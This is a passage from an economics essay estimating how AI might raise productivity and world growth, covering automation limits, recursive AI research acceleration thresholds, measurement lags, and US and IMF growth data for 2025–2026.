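The gain is smaller if some tasks still need people. Suppose every product requires all tasks in fixed proportions, and AI eliminates the cost of tasks that make up a fifth of total cost. Output can then rise to at most 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25 times its former level. Spread over ten years, that gain adds 2.2 percentage points to annual growth, and then the effect stops. AI continues to add to growth only if it takes over more tasks, or if customers switch to products that need fewer of the remaining ones.

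At the other extreme, machines could do all the work. Investment could then increase every input, and output would grow at

$$g = \frac{s}{v} - \delta$$

where *s* is the share of output that people invest, *v* the value of the machines needed to produce one unit of output a year, and *δ* the rate at which machines wear out. With a quarter of output invested and 5% of machines wearing out each year, the economy grows by 3.3% a year if *v* is 3, which is no faster than today. It grows by 20% a year if *v* is 1. Replacing every worker would not be enough for explosive growth unless the machines were also cheap relative to what they produce.

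AI could also keep raising investment. According to the Conference Board, information technology capital added 0.6 percentage points a year to world growth in 2000–2007 and 0.3 in 2024. A return to the 2000–2007 pace would therefore add about 0.3 points. Computers lose value quickly, so a growing share of the spending would go to replacing old ones.

AI could help poorer economies catch up by making technical advice cheaper, so they could adopt frontier methods sooner. If their adoption delays shortened by an extra six months every year, world growth would rise by about half a percentage point, weighting countries by GDP at purchasing power parity. But AI could also slow catch-up by automating work that poor countries now do for rich ones.

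AI can raise frontier productivity once, when firms adopt it for existing work, or repeatedly, when it helps researchers find new methods. Charles Jones's ideas equation shows how slowly the research effect would build up. Suppose AI raises the growth of the effective research workforce from 3% to 9% a year, with *γ* at one-third and no duplicated work.

| Years after the research workforce speeds up | Growth in output per person |
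|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 2.3% |
| Eventual limit | 3.0% |

Tripling the growth of research therefore adds only 0.7 percentage points after ten years. The delay between a discovery and its use in the economy would slow the effect further. A sudden jump in the number of effective researchers would raise growth at once, but the increase would fade as ideas got harder to find.

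### When AI speeds up AI research

The ideas equation takes the pace of AI's arrival as given, but AI could also speed up its own development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this would make progress accelerate without more people or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Their model builds on a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones on when automation leads to accelerating growth.

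The central variable is algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally capable system with half the computing power. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has fallen about 700-fold since then, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

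$$\frac{g_{\text{alg}}}{g_{\text{res}}} \times u \times c > 1$$

Here $g_{\text{alg}}$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_{\text{res}}$ is that of research effort, which combines people and computing power. Their ratio measures how much progress a given increase in effort has produced. Capability is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. *c* is how many points the score rises when algorithms improve, and *u* is how much each point adds to research effort.

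Cunningham and colleagues set the ratio to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set *c* to 6.5, so a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by 0.065 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, that increase adds about 1%, which eventually produces another 1% improvement in algorithms. Successive improvements grow if each point adds more than 15% and shrink if it adds less.

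Measuring *u* is the hard part. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time did not find conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

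The true figure is probably below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, and cite a survey of technical workers that puts the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, or 2–4% per point. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so it speeds up by less than engineers do. If salaries are about a third of the cost, as one estimate for training AI models suggests, even a fourfold gain for engineers adds only about 3% per point.

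The threshold is also uncertain because published estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. The table shows the threshold for several of these estimates, assuming research effort triples each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the fastest estimate, from 2026, Anthropic's self-reported gain would already exceed the threshold, although the lower figures for *u* would not. But research effort has probably also grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort also grew tenfold a year, the threshold would return to 15%. In a note for METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, two of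 the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Several bottlenecks could stop an acceleration after it began. AI may help with only some of the algorithms that a system needs. If part of the training process is already 50% efficient, research can at most double its efficiency. Better algorithms may also require more training compute, in which case progress would stall until companies bought more chips. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, so it is hard to tell from past progress what would happen with a fixed stock. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples, which illustrates the common criticism that AI finds only the easy improvements and leaves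 the rest to people.

Faster progress in AI research would not necessarily speed up the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in most jobs. AI may improve quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and slowly at others. Narrow capabilities are enough for AI to help improve AI, so algorithms could improve ever faster with little change in world output.

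Output matters more in a version of the model where a richer economy buys more computing power, which makes AI more capable and the economy richer still. If computing power grows in proportion to output, and computing power used for training raises capability as much as better algorithms do, this loop could sustain itself alone only if each point on the index raised world output by about 15%. At that rate, the last 16 points would have multiplied world output almost twelvefold. The loop is much stronger inside AI companies, where revenue has roughly tripled each year, though outside investors still fund most of their spending.

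### Which measures would move first

An acceleration that starts in research would reach the statistics in stages.

| Measure | When it could show an effect | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research output per researcher | Within months, in fields with a clear measure of progress | Easy tasks, self-reported gains, counting activity as results |
| Frontier output per hour | Within a few quarters if the effect is large | Revisions, layoffs, data-centre investment |
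| Frontier total factor productivity | A year or more later, because the data arrive late | Idle capacity, uncounted investment in reorganizing firms |
| World output per person | After AI spreads beyond a few rich countries | Population shifts, oil prices, the choice of weights |
| World output | About the same time as output per person | The same, plus changes in population growth |

World output is a poor measure of AI-driven acceleration, partly because advanced economies, where the gains would start, produce less than half of it at purchasing-power weights. If every advanced economy grew one percentage point faster and nothing else changed, world growth would rise by less than half a point. Output per person removes the effect of population growth, but the composition effect still lowers it.

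Output per hour in the United States is measured faster and better than world output, but it can rise without making anyone richer. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units, and AI takes over the work of five of them. If the five find equally productive jobs elsewhere, total output rises by 5%. If they don't, output stays at 100 while output per hour rises by 5.3%. Comparing output per hour with output per person shows which is happening.

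Data-centre construction can raise output before AI makes anyone more productive. A $300 billion rise in annual world spending on data centres would add about 0.25 percentage points to that year's growth at market exchange rates, if it displaced no other spending. If spending stayed at the new level the following year, it would add nothing to growth, and if it fell back to the old level, it would subtract about 0.25 points. Total factor productivity is a better guide than output growth in this respect because growth accounting subtracts the contribution of the new buildings and chips.

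Total factor productivity is noisy, however. Its typical yearly shock in the United States is a little under 1%, say 0.9 points. If the shocks are independent and the old trend is known, the average over *n* years has an uncertainty of $0.9/\sqrt{n}$. For a rise of *d* points in the trend to exceed twice that uncertainty takes

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.9}{d}\right)^2$$

years. A rise of two points would stand out within a year, and a rise of one point in about three. Half a point would take thirteen years. The old trend is itself in dispute, so the real waits are longer.

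Measuring research output per researcher in a single field avoids much of this noise. METR has tried this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated from interviews that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. At that rate, the 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work.

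METR then had six AI models try to improve a version from March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. If AI could produce the same gains more cheaply than people, a test like this would show it long before any national statistic did. METR stresses that the 16-hour figure is very uncertain, and most of that time went on ideas that failed. The contest also rewards easily checked improvements, which are likely to be what AI does best.

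The companies' own figures are harder to use. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this measures activity, and much of the code could be of little value. It also reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. This is closer to measuring research quality, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

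### The growth data for 2025 and 2026

World output shows no acceleration so far, since the IMF expects slower growth in 2026 than in 2025. Forecasters' estimates of 2025 growth differ by up to 0.4 percentage points, which is about the middle of the IMF's range for the effect of AI.

The flat total combines large movements in opposite directions. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) describes AI demand as helping countries that supply the technology industry and the war as hurting energy importers. By October, 32 countries accounted for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. The United States and China made up more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment.

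National figures can miss part of the investment boom. American spending on technology grew strongly in the last quarter of 2025, but the IMF found that imports offset its effect on American GDP. The equipment came largely from Asia, so the spending raised output there. World output includes both sides of the trade, so it is a better measure of the boom, though not of what the equipment later produces.

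There is also no sign yet that AI is helping poorer economies catch up. The IMF expects growth in emerging and developing economies to fall from 4.5% in 2025 to 3.7% in 2026, while growth in advanced economies rises from 2.0% to 2.1%. This would narrow the growth gap from 2.5 percentage points to 1.6. Energy prices explain much of the change, and the IMF expects the gap to return to 2.5 points in 2027.

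American productivity has been stronger. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), and at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone (Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). In that quarter, output rose at a 3.7% rate and hours at 0.1%, so the gain came from higher output, not fewer hours.

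How unusual productivity growth of 2.1% is depends on the baseline. It is almost exactly the average for 1987–2024, but 0.8 points above the additive trend of about 1.3%. Even that 0.8-point gap is no bigger than a typical yearly shock to productivity. Quarterly rates are even less reliable. The Bureau revised the second quarter's growth from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change almost as large as the 0.8-point gap.

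Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in 2007–2019. AI can't explain most of this improvement, because more than three-quarters of the later period came before February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI made even software engineers faster. AI's effect would have to show up as a further rise above 2.2%, and the latest yearly figure is slightly below that.

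Labour's share of American output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If AI were replacing workers, the share would be expected to fall because more income would go to the owners of computers and software. But the fall could equally reflect higher profits or growth in industries that employ few people. Output per hour in manufacturing rose at a rate of only 0.3%, which gives little support for a broad AI effect.

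In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% and productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is slightly under half a point a year for productivity. Even if they are right and the productivity gain continues, statisticians might need more than a decade of data to distinguish it from ordinary fluctuations.
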